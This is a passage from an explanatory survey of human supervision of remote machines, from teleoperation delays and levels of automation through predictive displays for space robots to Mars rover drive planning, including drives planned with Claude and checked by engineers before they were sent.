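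Brooks and Sheridan worked out the mathematics of correcting for the vehicle's movement. A second, jointed arm would attach to the structure and measure how the vehicle moved relative to it. The computer would add that movement to the operator's commands, so the working arm would automatically reach out another four centimetres and the operator could work as if the valve were standing still. Because the correction happens at the remote end, a slow link to the surface would not delay it.

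Brooks had not tested this. Kazuo Tani took up the problem at MIT in 1980. *Compensation for Object Motion in Remote Manipulation* (Tani, 1993) describes an experiment that evaluated the compensation by comparing operators' performance with a master-slave arm and an object on a moving table. One computer controlled both the arm and the table, so the benefit to the operator could be studied separately from the harder problem of measuring a real vehicle's drift.

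The operator and computer take turns with the nut program, whereas with motion compensation the operator steers throughout while the computer removes a disturbance.

### Ten levels of automation

SUPERMAN could run a program straight through or one step at a time, so the operator could have more or less control over the same arm. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a scale for such differences. Its ten levels of automation describe how decisions and actions are divided between person and machine, roughly as follows.

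| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has fully decided | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Lists options | Chooses |
| 3 | Lists options and recommends one | Chooses, with or without the advice |
| 4 | Selects one action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and does it once the person agrees | **Must approve** |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | **Can veto** |
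| 7 | Acts, then always reports | **Is only informed** |
| 8 | Acts, then reports if asked | Can ask afterwards |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if it determines that the person should know | May hear afterwards |
| 10 | Also determines whether to act at all | May hear afterwards |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator leaves the room for an hour, an arm at level 5 stays where it is, while an arm at level 6 goes ahead.

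The operator also needs enough time to veto an action. If messages take two seconds to go up to the ship and back, and the operator needs ten seconds to read and decide, the computer has to wait at least 12 seconds before acting. With a shorter wait, the machine is nominally at level 6, but the operator has no more control than at level 7.

### One scale and several functions

A single number may not show which part of the work a machine has taken over. With SUPERMAN, the operator finds a nut and decides to remove it, which suggests level 1, but the computer then makes every movement and tests whether the nut is free. A sonar system that picks out objects but leaves all decisions to the pilot might also get a 1, although it automates perception instead of movement. The two machines can fail in different ways, and their operators need to watch for different things.

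In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) responded to this problem by dividing the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. The ten-level scale mainly describes the third function. By this account, SUPERMAN heavily automates carrying out the nut task but barely automates choosing the task.

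The model also helps designers decide how far to automate each function. Parasuraman and colleagues would first consider how automation affects people's workload, their awareness of the situation and the skills they may lose through lack of practice. They would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. In air traffic control, for example, they think gathering and analysing information could be highly automated, but that the computer should at most suggest a decision when the risk is high.

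The four functions are not always easy to separate. The operator sees SUPERMAN's test for a free nut as one action, but the test gathers information, interprets it and selects the next movement. The model still shows a weakness in approval that the ten levels do not. If an AI agent has chosen which files to read and how to summarise them, the person who approves its next step at level 5 may be judging that step only from information the agent selected.

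### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and either can take over parts of it. A consultant lets the agent lead and gives expertise and preferences when asked. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential. An observer can watch and use an emergency stop, but the agent can finish its work without the user. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can still have a user in the operator role.

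Both scales run from human control to machine control, but Sheridan and Verplank's levels mostly describe how one decision gets made, while the five roles describe a working relationship that may last for hours. The collaborator role has no single equivalent among the ten levels because control passes back and forth. SUPERMAN's operators worked in much this way when they placed the hand on each block and left the computer to carry the block to a bucket. The older scale also largely leaves out the consultant's contribution of knowledge the machine lacks.

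The word "approver" can mislead readers comparing the two scales. At level 5, the computer needs approval for every action it selects, but Feng and colleagues' approver may see only a few of the agent's actions. The agent is then at level 5 for those actions and at level 7 or above for the rest. The observer's emergency stop also differs from the veto at level 6, because the agent does not announce each action and wait. The agent may already have deleted the file by the time the observer reacts.

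## Predictive displays for space robots

Programs like SUPERMAN's reduce how often an operator has to wait. A predictive display immediately shows the expected result of a command, so the operator can start the next move before the real picture arrives.

Engineers developed these displays largely for robots in orbit, where the delay is much longer than the distance suggests. Penin and Matsumoto put the round-trip delay to low Earth orbit at 0.4 seconds or more, but processing on the satellite and in relay stations can raise it to about six seconds. In *Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*, Kim, Schenker and Bejczy expected a delay of two to eight seconds for a robot controlled from the ground through several satellites.

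### A drawn arm over a delayed picture

An early predictive display came from MIT, where Sheridan supervised Noyes's thesis *Superposition of graphics on low bit rate video* (1984). Sheridan (1984) explains how it worked in *Review of Teleoperator Research*. The operator's control signals went simultaneously to the remote arm and to a computer model of the arm, which was drawn as a line figure over the latest video picture. The figure moved at once, and the arm in the picture followed after the full round-trip delay. If the operator stopped for that long, the figure and the arm coincided. Each picture appeared as a complete snapshot, so every part of it was equally old.

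In the earlier example, a gripper overshoots a block because the picture arrives three seconds late. With a predictive display, the operator sees the drawn gripper reach the block after three seconds and stops the motion. If the model is right, the real gripper also stops at the block, and the delayed picture shows this at six seconds.

A predictive display saves time by reducing the number of waits in Sheridan and Ferrell's formula. In the earlier example, three waits with a delay of 2.1 seconds lengthened a four-second task to 10.9 seconds. If the operator trusts the prediction enough to wait only once, at the end, the task takes 4 + 1 × (2.1 + 0.2) = 6.3 seconds. A task that already needed only one wait would be no faster. The display should therefore help most with precise work, which needs many waits, but precise work also needs the most accurate model.

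Sheridan reports that, with delays of one to three seconds, the display reliably reduced completion times for a variety of manipulation tasks "by 50-150 percent." This probably means that operators took 50% to 150% longer without the display, since no task can become more than 100% shorter. The display would then have saved 33% to 60% of the time. The invented example above, with a saving of 42%, falls within that range. Later literature also credits Noyes and Sheridan with a time improvement of over 70%. That is consistent with Sheridan's figures if it means that operators took over 70% longer without the display, but too high if it means that the display saved over 70% of the time.

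Penin and Matsumoto quote Sheridan's rule of thumb that a predictive display is worth having when the delay is more than about half a second and the operator's movements are mostly slower than one cycle a second.

### What the model has to contain

To predict a free movement, the computer needs the lengths of the arm's segments, the angles of its joints, and the position, direction and focal length of the camera. The operator's commands determine the rest, because the arm touches nothing that could change its path. Penin and Matsumoto add that space robots move so slowly that the model can leave out their dynamics (the effects of mass and momentum). A small error in the model then usually causes only a small error in the prediction.

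Even free movement is not perfectly predictable. Arms built for space are light and flexible, have some play in their joints, and are affected by temperature changes. According to Penin and Matsumoto, the hand can end up a significant distance from the position indicated by the joint sensors. They suggest putting marks on the robot and using computer vision to find its true position.

Contact is harder to predict because a small error can change the outcome completely. For example, a peg two millimetres off centre may slide into a hole, while one three millimetres off lands on the rim. In a training simulator for this task, Kim and colleagues had to distinguish three conditions with the peg outside the hole (touching nothing, the wall or the entrance) and four with it inside (touching nothing, or touching at its side, its tip or two points). The same command moves the peg differently depending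 on whether it is in the hole. Even this simulator left out friction and treated the hole as perfectly rigid. To predict the forces on a real satellite, an engineer would also have to know the stiffness and friction of its parts.

Buzan, an MIT researcher whose work Penin and Matsumoto summarise, tried predicting forces as well as positions. Predicting position alone was inadequate for contact tasks because it gave the operator no sense of depth or contact. Buzan compared several ways of returning forces to the operator's hands, with delays of two to four seconds. One method used the prediction for quick changes and the delayed measurement for slow ones. That method worked less well than hoped, but the predictive display helped with or without force feedback, and predicted forces were very important when the operator could see little. The evidence is fairly weak for real robots, since the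 tasks allowed movement in only one direction and a computer also simulated the "real" arm and its surroundings.

Better models also make it less clear why anyone should still operate the arm by hand, a problem Penin and Matsumoto call the Roseborough Dilemma. If the model is poor, the operator's commands may have no effect or press the arm too hard against something, but if it is almost perfect, an engineer could program the task to run automatically. They reply that a perfect model is impossible in practice. They see the display as a source of approximate cues until the real picture arrives, and would leave the robot to handle the remaining differences between the model and the remote site. This seems right for a one-time job, where building a perfect model would take longer than the job itself.

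### The phantom robot at JPL

By 1990, computers could draw a realistic arm fast enough to replace the line figure. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990), in *The phantom robot*, laid a detailed image of a PUMA, an industrial robot arm, over the camera's view of the real one. The operator moved this phantom against a still picture of the task, and the real arm followed after the delay. Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1992), in *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay*, add that the image made control easier by giving cues of depth, perspective and lighting. The operator could also choose a wire-frame phantom, which did not hide the real arm behind it.

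The phantom has to appear exactly where the camera would show the real arm. To line them up, the operator used a mouse to mark points on the model and the same points in the camera picture. The computer then worked out the twelve numbers of a matrix that converts positions in space into positions on the screen. Each pair of points gives two equations, one for the horizontal position and one for the vertical, so six pairs are enough. With the simplest method, the part of the matrix that should describe the camera's rotation may not be a true rotation. Kim and colleagues therefore also offered a method that describes the rotation by three angles, which avoids this error.

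The first test was a very simple tapping task. Bejczy and colleagues report that the display improved performance significantly during free motion with a long delay, but they give no figure in their summary for the time saved. They also found that general three-dimensional tasks seemed to need two camera views or a stereoscopic display. In a single flat picture, a phantom gripper that covers a bolt may be around it or well in front of it. Black's students had the same trouble judging depth when lowering a peg towards a hole.

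JPL then tried the method over a long distance, operating an arm at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center with a varying delay of up to several seconds (Kim, Schenker and colleagues, 1993, *Advanced operator interface design with preview/predictive displays for ground-controlled space telerobotic servicing*). The arm exchanged a replaceable satellite unit in a simulation on the ground. This required a model of the unit as well as the arm. *Demonstration of a high-fidelity predictive/preview display technique for telerobotic servicing in space* (Kim and Bejczy, 1993) describes how JPL fitted both models to the camera pictures.

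Kim reports that alignment with four camera views had an average error of 5.1 millimetres during tool insertion and a maximum of 10.7 millimetres at a 95% confidence level. Two well-chosen views, for instance almost at right angles to each other, could be nearly as accurate as four. These results show how well the model matched the site, but not how much time the display saved.

### Rehearsing a movement before sending it

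A predictive display shows the operator the expected result of a command that is already on its way to the robot. Sheridan contrasts this with a planning simulator, which sends commands only to the model until the operator is satisfied. If the simulated arm hits a panel in a planning simulator, the operator can try another route, but with a predictive display, a correction may not reach the real arm in time.

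JPL's system offered both. In preview mode, the operator could practise on the model, watch a movement planned earlier, or record a rehearsal and later send it to the robot. Kim and colleagues thought automatic execution was suitable for movements through free space, but they preferred manual control for contact because the calibration was not accurate enough. They also wanted the operator to be able to stop the robot at any time. However, if a round trip takes six seconds, a stop command reaches the arm at least six seconds after the event that prompted it.

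Rehearsal can also show that a plan will not work. Astronauts repaired the Solar Maximum satellite in 1984, and Kim and colleagues later used a model to plan the same repair with two robot arms. The screwdriver could not reach some of the screws at a right angle when an equipment panel was open at 100 degrees, but it could reach them all at 115 degrees. The software also marked parts in red when the two arms collided. For similar reasons, Mars rover planners simulate drives before sending the commands to the rover, and users of AI agents can preview some actions before approving them.

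Rehearsal takes time, though an operator may be able to recover some of it. Conway's "teleautomation," another system in Penin and Matsumoto's survey, let the operator work through easy parts of a task faster than the robot would and spend longer on difficult ones. The operator could also try several paths on the model and send only the best. The test was limited to moving a drawn arm over squares on a screen, with a four-second delay and no physical contact.

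### ROTEX on the Space Shuttle

In 1993 the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested prediction on a robot in orbit. Its ROTEX experiment flew a small six-axis arm inside a laboratory rack on the Space Shuttle Columbia. According to DLR's *ROTEX (1988–1993)*, the gripper had two force sensors at the wrist, touch sensors, nine laser range finders and two tiny cameras. The robot assembled a grid structure, disconnected and reconnected a replaceable unit, and caught a floating object.

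DLR tested four ways of controlling the robot. In the first, the robot ran programs that engineers had written on the ground. In the second, astronauts operated it from inside the spacecraft using a stereo television picture. In the third, operators on the ground used predictive graphics to work through a delay of five to seven seconds. In the fourth, called tele-sensor-programming, an operator demonstrated the task in a simulation that included what the robot's sensors should detect, and the robot later carried out the task in orbit using its real sensors.

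Suppose the operator moves a simulated gripper towards a connector until its range finder reads two centimetres. If the real connector is half a centimetre further away than in the model, the real robot can keep going until its own range finder gives the same reading. Penin and Matsumoto explain that the operator commanded only the overall movement, and the robot used sensor data to correct the details. This made the robot less dependent on exact positions, but the engineers needed a very detailed model of the surroundings, the sensors and the robot's corrections.

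Catching the floating object was the hardest task. *Vision-guided grasping in Space* describes the attempt on 3 May 1993. The object was a metal cube with two-centimetre sides, its corners cut off to leave a pattern of bright triangles and dark squares. An operator first positioned the hand so that its cameras could see the object. Computers near Munich then took over, analysed the pictures and sent commands back through a chain of satellites, with a delay that varied and could exceed six seconds. The automatic grasp took about eleven seconds. With a six-second delay, a person using move-and-wait would have seen the result of only one correction in that time.

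The capture was possible because a floating object moves predictably while nothing touches it. The computers estimated its position and motion, predicted what the cameras should see and used the difference from the actual picture to improve the estimate. They could then calculate where the object would be when a command arrived. In one dimension, if a picture is *T* seconds old and shows the object at position *x* with an estimated speed *v*, the present position is about

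x_now = x + v × T

An error in *v* therefore produces a position error that grows in proportion to the delay. In an invented example, a speed error of one millimetre a second becomes a position error of six millimetres after six seconds, almost a third of the width of ROTEX's cube. Once the gripper touches the object, the old estimate of the object's motion no longer holds.

*Telerobotics with large time delays* (Hirzinger, Landzettel and Fagerer, 1994) reports that prediction compensated for delays of up to seven seconds and that the capture was controlled fully automatically from the ground. The capture is good evidence that a computer can predict free motion well enough to act on it, but weaker evidence about human operators using a predictive display, because no person steered the final grasp. The published accounts by Hirzinger and colleagues and DLR list the tasks completed but give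 no times with and without prediction.

DLR later avoided most of the delay for about six minutes at a time. Its *Remote control for space* describes ROKVISS, a robot arm on the International Space Station that operators controlled with force feedback from a ground station in Bavaria. This worked only while the space station was passing overhead.

### Teleprogramming at the University of Pennsylvania

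The JPL operators mostly sent movements, which the real arm had to copy closely. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to turn the movements into instructions that would still work if the model was slightly wrong. *Model Based Teleoperation To Eliminate Feedback Delay* (Paul, Funda and colleagues, 1991) proposed that the operator do the whole task in a simulation, while a computer monitored the operator's actions and generated a program for the remote robot.

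The operator used a small hand-held robot arm as the control. When the simulated arm touched a wall, motors in the hand-held arm pushed back, so the operator could feel the wall without delay. This avoids the instability that delayed force feedback causes, because the force comes from the simulation and not from the distant robot.

Suppose the operator touches the bottom of a box and slides along it into a corner. The computer turns this into roughly three commands:

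1. Move towards the point of contact while checking for a force from the surface.
2. When the force appears, keep pressing against the surface as hard as the operator did.
3. Slide to the corner while checking for a force from that direction.

The computer has to infer what the operator meant. A slightly curved movement, for example, might be deliberate or an unsteady attempt at a straight line. Paul and colleagues proposed that the operator describe the task in advance, as in "moving into the corner of the box," so that the computer would know which contacts to expect. In *Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay* (1993), Paul, Lindsay and colleagues added "synthetic fixtures," gentle forces that draw the operator's hand towards a likely position or path. The operator can relax and follow the pull to move in a straight line but has to push against it to do something else, which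 makes the intention clearer in both cases.

The commands contain no conditions such as "if the bolt is stuck, try again." Paul and colleagues argue that a programmer cannot foresee everything that might go wrong, especially since each correction can fail too. They leave these decisions to the operator, who only has to deal with errors that occur. SUPERMAN's nut program did contain a condition, but it only checked whether the nut was free.

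By the end of the project's second year, the system could explore a box with a delay of about three seconds and run for up to 30 minutes at a time. This shows it was reliable on an easy task, but not that it was faster than move-and-wait. Error recovery was still primitive. Penin and Matsumoto report that the main problems arose because the simulation did not include the physical effects of contact between the robot and its surroundings.

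In the 1993 system, commands no longer specified how hard to press, and the robot set its own force limits. It could use an impact wrench and a winch without sensors on the tools by measuring the movements and forces they produced at its wrist. For slicing a thermal blanket, the researchers gave the robot a controller that worked independently and requested the operator's help when its rules conflicted.

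### Commands already sent when an error occurs

If the robot gets stuck, the image flashes, the simulation returns to the state in which the error occurred, and the forces on the operator's control change to match. The 1993 version could also replay the forces and movements that led to the error, so the operator could feel what had gone wrong. The operator then continues from the error state.

When a command fails, the operator of a remote robot may send several more before learning of the failure. Suppose a signal takes 1.5 seconds each way, and the operator sends one command a second, starting at zero seconds. If the first command fails on arrival, the operator learns of this at three seconds, after sending commands at one and two seconds and perhaps another at three. The operator chose these commands assuming that the first would succeed. If the first command was supposed to bring the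 robot's arm to a wall, a later command to slide along the wall may send the arm through empty space.

The robot therefore has to stop at the failed command and discard everything the operator sent before the reset. In the example, old commands can keep arriving until 4.5 seconds. The robot also needs to recognise the first command of the new series, perhaps by a number that increases with every reset. Conway's teleautomation used command queues at both ends to keep the two sides consistent, and a "time brake" to give the operator a chance to react to errors.

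Working far ahead of the robot is worthwhile only if errors are rare, because the operator loses more work with each error as the delay grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose the operator sends one command a second and one in twenty fails. If the round trip takes three seconds, each failure wastes about three commands, or roughly one for every seven that the robot executes. If it takes twenty seconds, each failure wastes about twenty, or about half of all commands sent.

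Resetting the simulation does not undo anything at the remote site. If the robot knocked a bolt loose before it stopped, the bolt is still loose, and the simulation will not show that unless a camera or sensor has detected it.

### When the model no longer matches the site

A predictive display is most misleading when its model is wrong and the operator has no reason to doubt it. For example, if someone has bumped a camera or a satellite part has shifted, the display can show the gripper closing around a handle that the real gripper has missed.

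Drawing the prediction over the camera picture helps operators notice a mismatch, because they can see the lines separate from the real edges. But Penin and Matsumoto warn that keeping the two aligned for every movement and camera view is difficult, and that poor alignment causes stress. By 2002, almost all recent systems showed the graphics and the video on separate displays. Operators could then view the model from any angle, but had to compare it with the delayed video to find a mismatch.

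Recalibration can correct the model, but JPL's results show that several millimetres of error may remain even after careful work, and the robot has to handle that error itself. Suppose the model places a surface 100 millimetres away, but it is at 97. An arm commanded to move to 100 will be stopped three millimetres short. If the arm resists displacement with 20 newtons per millimetre, it will press on the surface with about 60 newtons. A softer wrist, at two newtons per millimetre, will press with only about six. JPL used this approach, called compliance, for contact and insertion. Penin and Matsumoto caution that it can confuse operators who do not know how the robot adjusts its own movements.

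A guarded move deals with the same error by ending when the robot detects contact. The arm stops at 97 millimetres if the surface is there, or continues to 103 if it is further away. It also stops if it touches something at 60 millimetres, which suggests an obstacle. In teleprogramming, the computer sends a guarded move whenever the operator brings two objects together in the simulation. But a guarded move corrects errors only along the direction of travel. If the hole is five millimetres to the left of its position in the model, the peg will stop safely against the wrong part of the surface.

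The robot also has to detect contact reliably. Paul and colleagues used running averages and statistical methods so that the robot could work with both soft and hard objects. They also tried to recognise contact from vibrations in the robot's wrist. The strength of the vibrations changed on contact but their frequencies hardly did, and the researchers doubted that strength alone would reliably indicate contact.

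Tsumaki and colleagues built a system, also reviewed by Penin and Matsumoto, in which the simulated and real robots could touch an object at different times. Each robot moved at the speed the operator commanded until it met the object, then pressed with the force the operator applied. The system therefore still worked when the model's predicted contact time was slightly wrong. With a delay of up to five seconds, operators used it to exchange a satellite unit and to open and close a door.

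An operator can also act more cautiously where the model is uncertain. Paul and colleagues describe a proposal to use colours to show how uncertain an object's position is. The operator could reach straight for an object whose position is well known, but feel for the edges of one whose position is uncertain before grasping it. This would be useful for satellite repair, where the model may be incomplete from the start. In *A Virtual Reality Planning Environment for High-Risk, High-Latency Teleoperation*, Pryor, Wang and colleagues point out that robots may have to work on satellites not designed for servicing, and that operators sometimes do not know a structure's exact shape in advance.

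## Daily command cycles of Mars rovers

Predictive displays help with delays of a few seconds, but a signal to Mars and back takes many minutes. Suppose the round trip takes 40 minutes and an operator uses move-and-wait to drive a rover one metre at a time. Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021, usually has at most about four hours a day for driving, so it would cover about six metres a day.

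The driving time is short for reasons that have little to do with the delay. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) explain in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that the motors must be warm, the Sun must be high enough not to shine into the navigation cameras, and the rover must generally stop while it communicates with Earth or a relay spacecraft.

Planning on Earth also takes far longer than the signal takes to travel. The reaction time in Sheridan and Ferrell's formula is a fraction of a second in the laboratory, but for a rover it is a planning shift of several hours. Operators therefore send about one plan per sol (a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day), and each plan has to contain enough work to last until the next.

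### One planning cycle

The cycle starts with the data from the previous drive. An analyst checks whether a fault stopped the drive early, whether all the wheels are on the ground and whether the pictures show a hazard near or under the rover. The analyst then gives a "Go" or "No-Go" for more driving. The link cannot carry all the data in time for the next shift, so the rover sends what is needed for this decision first. Details such as why the rover took a particular path may arrive later.

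When a rover's data arrive late, the team plans less activity for it. NASA's *Sols 1872-1875* describes a day when the first data from the Curiosity rover arrived about 45 minutes after planning had begun. The team did not have time to confirm that the rover was stable enough to move its arm, so they planned observations from a distance and a short drive.

Next, the team chooses the day's goals. Planners have usually already drawn the general route on orbital images. For the Rapid Traverse Campaign, a month of fast driving in spring 2022, they could send the rover 2.4 kilometres through a field of sand ripples or 4.8 kilometres around it. They chose the longer route because they expected the rover to cover 200 to 250 metres a day there, but less than 50 on many days among the ripples. They forecast 22 drives, and it took 24. The goals also have to fit the rover's resources. NASA describes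 a shared planning program that models power and data and continuously checks the plan against its constraints.

The rover planners, the engineers who drive the rover, then sketch the drive on a map. Software turns the sketch into commands and updates them whenever a planner moves a point. The planners usually choose the exact path for up to the first 30 metres, where the rover's latest pictures give a clear view, and simulate how the rover will interact with the ground there. Beyond that, they set waypoints up to about 120 metres apart and let the rover navigate between them. Other programs estimate how long the drive will take and check the commands for errors.

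According to Lydia Kivrak, a student collaborator from the University of Florida, the team ends a planning day by locking the plan and reviewing it once more in a final meeting. The whole planning process takes about six hours. The team then sends the plan to Mars and waits for the rover to drive, photograph its new surroundings and report its position.

### Planning without the latest position

The team plans on five days a week, so a Friday plan usually covers three sols. On some other days, the data arrive too late for the daytime shift because the Martian day no longer lines up with the working day on Earth. Waiting for the data would waste every second sol.

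Rankin and colleagues describe a way around this called an opportunistic extension. The planners resend the previous drive with waypoints added at the end. The rover stores the number of its current leg, so it skips the legs it has finished and continues from where it stopped. In April 2022 it covered 699.9 metres in three sols this way, although on each planning day the team did not yet know how the previous sol's drive had gone.

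An extension still works after an early stop, unlike the queued commands in teleprogramming, because the rover has the whole route and can join it at any point. But the extension only works if the rover can handle whatever it meets on the way.

### Finding a path between waypoints

Perseverance's self-driving system is called AutoNav. Cameras on the rover's mast take a pair of pictures about once every metre, and the rover calculates a height map of the ground from the differences between them. The navigation software then lists possible paths and ranks them.

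A second program checks the highest-ranked paths for safety. *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) explains that this program estimates the highest and lowest position each wheel could take, then tests the worst combinations. A path therefore fails if the rover's underside might scrape a rock, even if the rover would probably clear it. If all the best paths fail, the program works through the rest of the list, which can take a long time. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes checks at dozens of rover positions along hundreds of paths. The study used machine learning to rank the paths better, which greatly reduced the number of checks without lowering the success rate.

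The engineers also limit how far the rover may tilt. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoNav was at first limited to slopes of 16 degrees, based on how a test rover had performed in pure sand. This was enough for nearly all driving on the crater floor for three years. Then, for two months in 2024, the team could not use AutoNav because the ground was too steep or too rocky. Engineers later changed the limits after checking in many simulated drives that performance would not suffer.

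Another limit applies to wheel slip. If the wheels turn far enough to cover ten metres but the rover advances only five, the slip is 50%. The rover measures its actual movement by comparing successive pictures, a method called visual odometry, and stops if the slip exceeds the limit. During a climb in autumn 2024, slip in loose sand stopped many drives even after the team had raised the limit. The planners got the rover up the hill by driving it sideways across the slope and backwards towards firmer ground.

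AutoNav measures the shape of the ground but not how soft it is. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) notes that slip and soft soil can make driving difficult even where the shape of the terrain looks passable. The planners therefore mark suspected sand traps as keep-out zones, which AutoNav must avoid. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) reports that the Opportunity rover, which landed in 2004, got stuck in a sand ripple in 2005 and that its team needed 39 sols to free it.

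### Stopping safely

The rover can handle some unexpected events without stopping for the day. According to JPL, an onboard planner has been in control since October 2023 and adjusts the schedule if an activity fails or takes more or less time than expected. But if the rover cannot find a safe way to continue a drive, it stops and waits for instructions.

This happened on the last day of a three-sol plan during the Rapid Traverse Campaign. The rover had to pass between two craters, and the planners had marked both rims as keep-out zones. A rover's estimate of its position gets less certain as it drives, so the rover has to stay further from each zone. If a corridor is 12 metres wide and the estimate may be wrong by two metres, the rover can use the middle eight, but if the estimate may be wrong by six metres, it can't use any of the corridor. After about 470 metres, AutoNav could find no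 path that was sure to avoid both zones, and the rover stopped. The planners had expected this, and they used new pictures to correct the position estimate before sending the rover through.

The campaign's other early stop came unexpectedly, when a software fault restarted the rover's computer on the first sol of a three-sol plan. The rover went into a safe standby mode, and the team lost the next two drives and spent another two sols on recovery. The other 22 drives all continued until their time ran out.

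Stopping can also be unnecessary. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, and two drives ended early. For the third, the planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. Maimone and colleagues explain that the rover was designed to free itself even after 20 metres of wheel movement without progress, and the ground had proved firm. The planners accepted a longer open-loop move but based its length on how much error the rover could recover from.

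A newer function may allow much longer plans. In February 2026, Perseverance corrected its own position by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. The processor that does this has some faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within ten centimetres.

### How far rovers have driven themselves

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance passed Opportunity's record for the greatest distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). It had driven 45.22 kilometres in five and a half years, while Opportunity took almost 15 years to cover about the same distance (collectSPACE, 2026). Perseverance used AutoNav to assess the terrain for more than 90% of the way, compared with about 5% for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit.

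A rover can assess the terrain without choosing its own path, so measures of autonomous driving can differ. Maimone and colleagues also call over 90% of the driving autonomous, but their breakdown by driving mode shows that, up to 11 December 2025, the rover had covered 31,857 metres, or 75% of the total, in the mode that lets it steer around obstacles. It had followed the path sent from Earth for another 23%. The figure of over 90% probably includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground but kept to the planners' path. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) also use the broader measure in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, reporting that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the first Martian year and that the previous record was Opportunity's 2.4 kilometres in 14 years.

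Older rovers seldom used self-driving because it was slow, since they had to stop to process each set of pictures. Perseverance can usually process them while it drives. The table uses figures from Rankin and colleagues.

| Rover | Landed | Greatest distance in 31 sols | Usual pause at each step of self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner | 1997 | 69 m | Unknown |
| Spirit | 2004 | 1,726 m | About 2 minutes |
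| Opportunity | 2004 | 1,906 m | About 2 minutes |
| Curiosity | 2012 | 1,553 m | About 2 minutes |
| Perseverance | 2021 | 5,063 m | None, unless steering |

AutoNav planned 94.8% of the 5,063 metres Perseverance drove, but conditions were unusually good for it because the team had chosen an easy route and put most scientific work aside. Curiosity's team had used self-driving less, partly because the rover's wheels were damaged.

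Perseverance's longest drive in one sol was 411.7 metres, on 19 June 2025. It took about four hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). According to *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, the distances rovers drive without human involvement are still in the hundreds of metres, and freeing a stuck rover or using its arm depends much more on people.

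### The drives planned with Claude

In December 2025 Anthropic's AI model Claude took over part of the planners' work. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December along waypoints from Claude. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the total as about 400 metres, but JPL's figures add up to 456.

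JPL's engineers set up the process in Claude Code. They gave Claude pictures from a high-resolution camera in orbit, data on the slope of the terrain, and information from their years of driving rovers. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a path from ten-metre segments. It then criticised and revised its own draft. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language.

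The engineers ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin," a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. Anthropic says that the team uses this simulation every day and that it predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route. Even a simulation this detailed can miss a hazard that is absent from its terrain data.

The rover drivers also reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. JPL's statement that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners therefore seems too broad, at least for ground close to the rover. JPL also says the route was created "without the input of human route planners,"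 which can only be true of the version before the drivers' changes.

Claude worked at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because its plan took effect only after people approved it. They approved more than 200 metres of driving at once. Between waypoints, the rover worked at about level 7. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover comparing several paths as it drove, and the team learned of its choices only afterwards.

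A mistake in Claude's plan could have caused harm only if the simulation, the drivers and the rover's own hazard checks all missed it. But these protections are not fully independent. If soft sand looks like firm ground both from orbit and from the rover, all three may fail to detect it until the wheels start to slip.

The drives are good evidence that an AI model can write a rover plan that experts will accept with few changes. They are weaker evidence that the routes were good, because AutoNav can steer around obstacles even if the waypoints are mediocre. There were only two drives, and neither JPL nor Anthropic compares them with routes that people planned over the same ground. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time, but the accounts include no measured times.

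The case also provides little evidence about how safe it is to approve large steps in everyday agent work. Perseverance's robotic operations team has had up to 60 engineers, and a planning day lasts about six hours, more than twice as long as the second drive, which took two and a half hours. A developer may approve a coding agent's plan in a minute, with no tested replica of the system to try it on. A rover that stops early is also usually safe where it is, whereas an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable.

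## Neglect time and fan-out in experiments with many robots

A team of engineers runs one Mars rover. Around 2003, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah began to study the reverse, in which one person runs many robots. If a robot can work for a while without attention, its operator can use that time to instruct another. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep working at once. It depends mainly on how long each robot can work alone and how long the person takes to give it its next instruction.

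### The neglect curve

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that has to reach a target among trees and rocks. The user gives it a compass direction, and it drives that way until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its effectiveness at any moment is how fast it is approaching the target.

On a single run, the robot's effectiveness stays level until it reaches a tree, then drops to zero. Because the distance to the next tree varies, the average over many runs falls gradually the longer the robot goes without attention. This average is the neglect curve, and its shape describes the robot's neglect tolerance.

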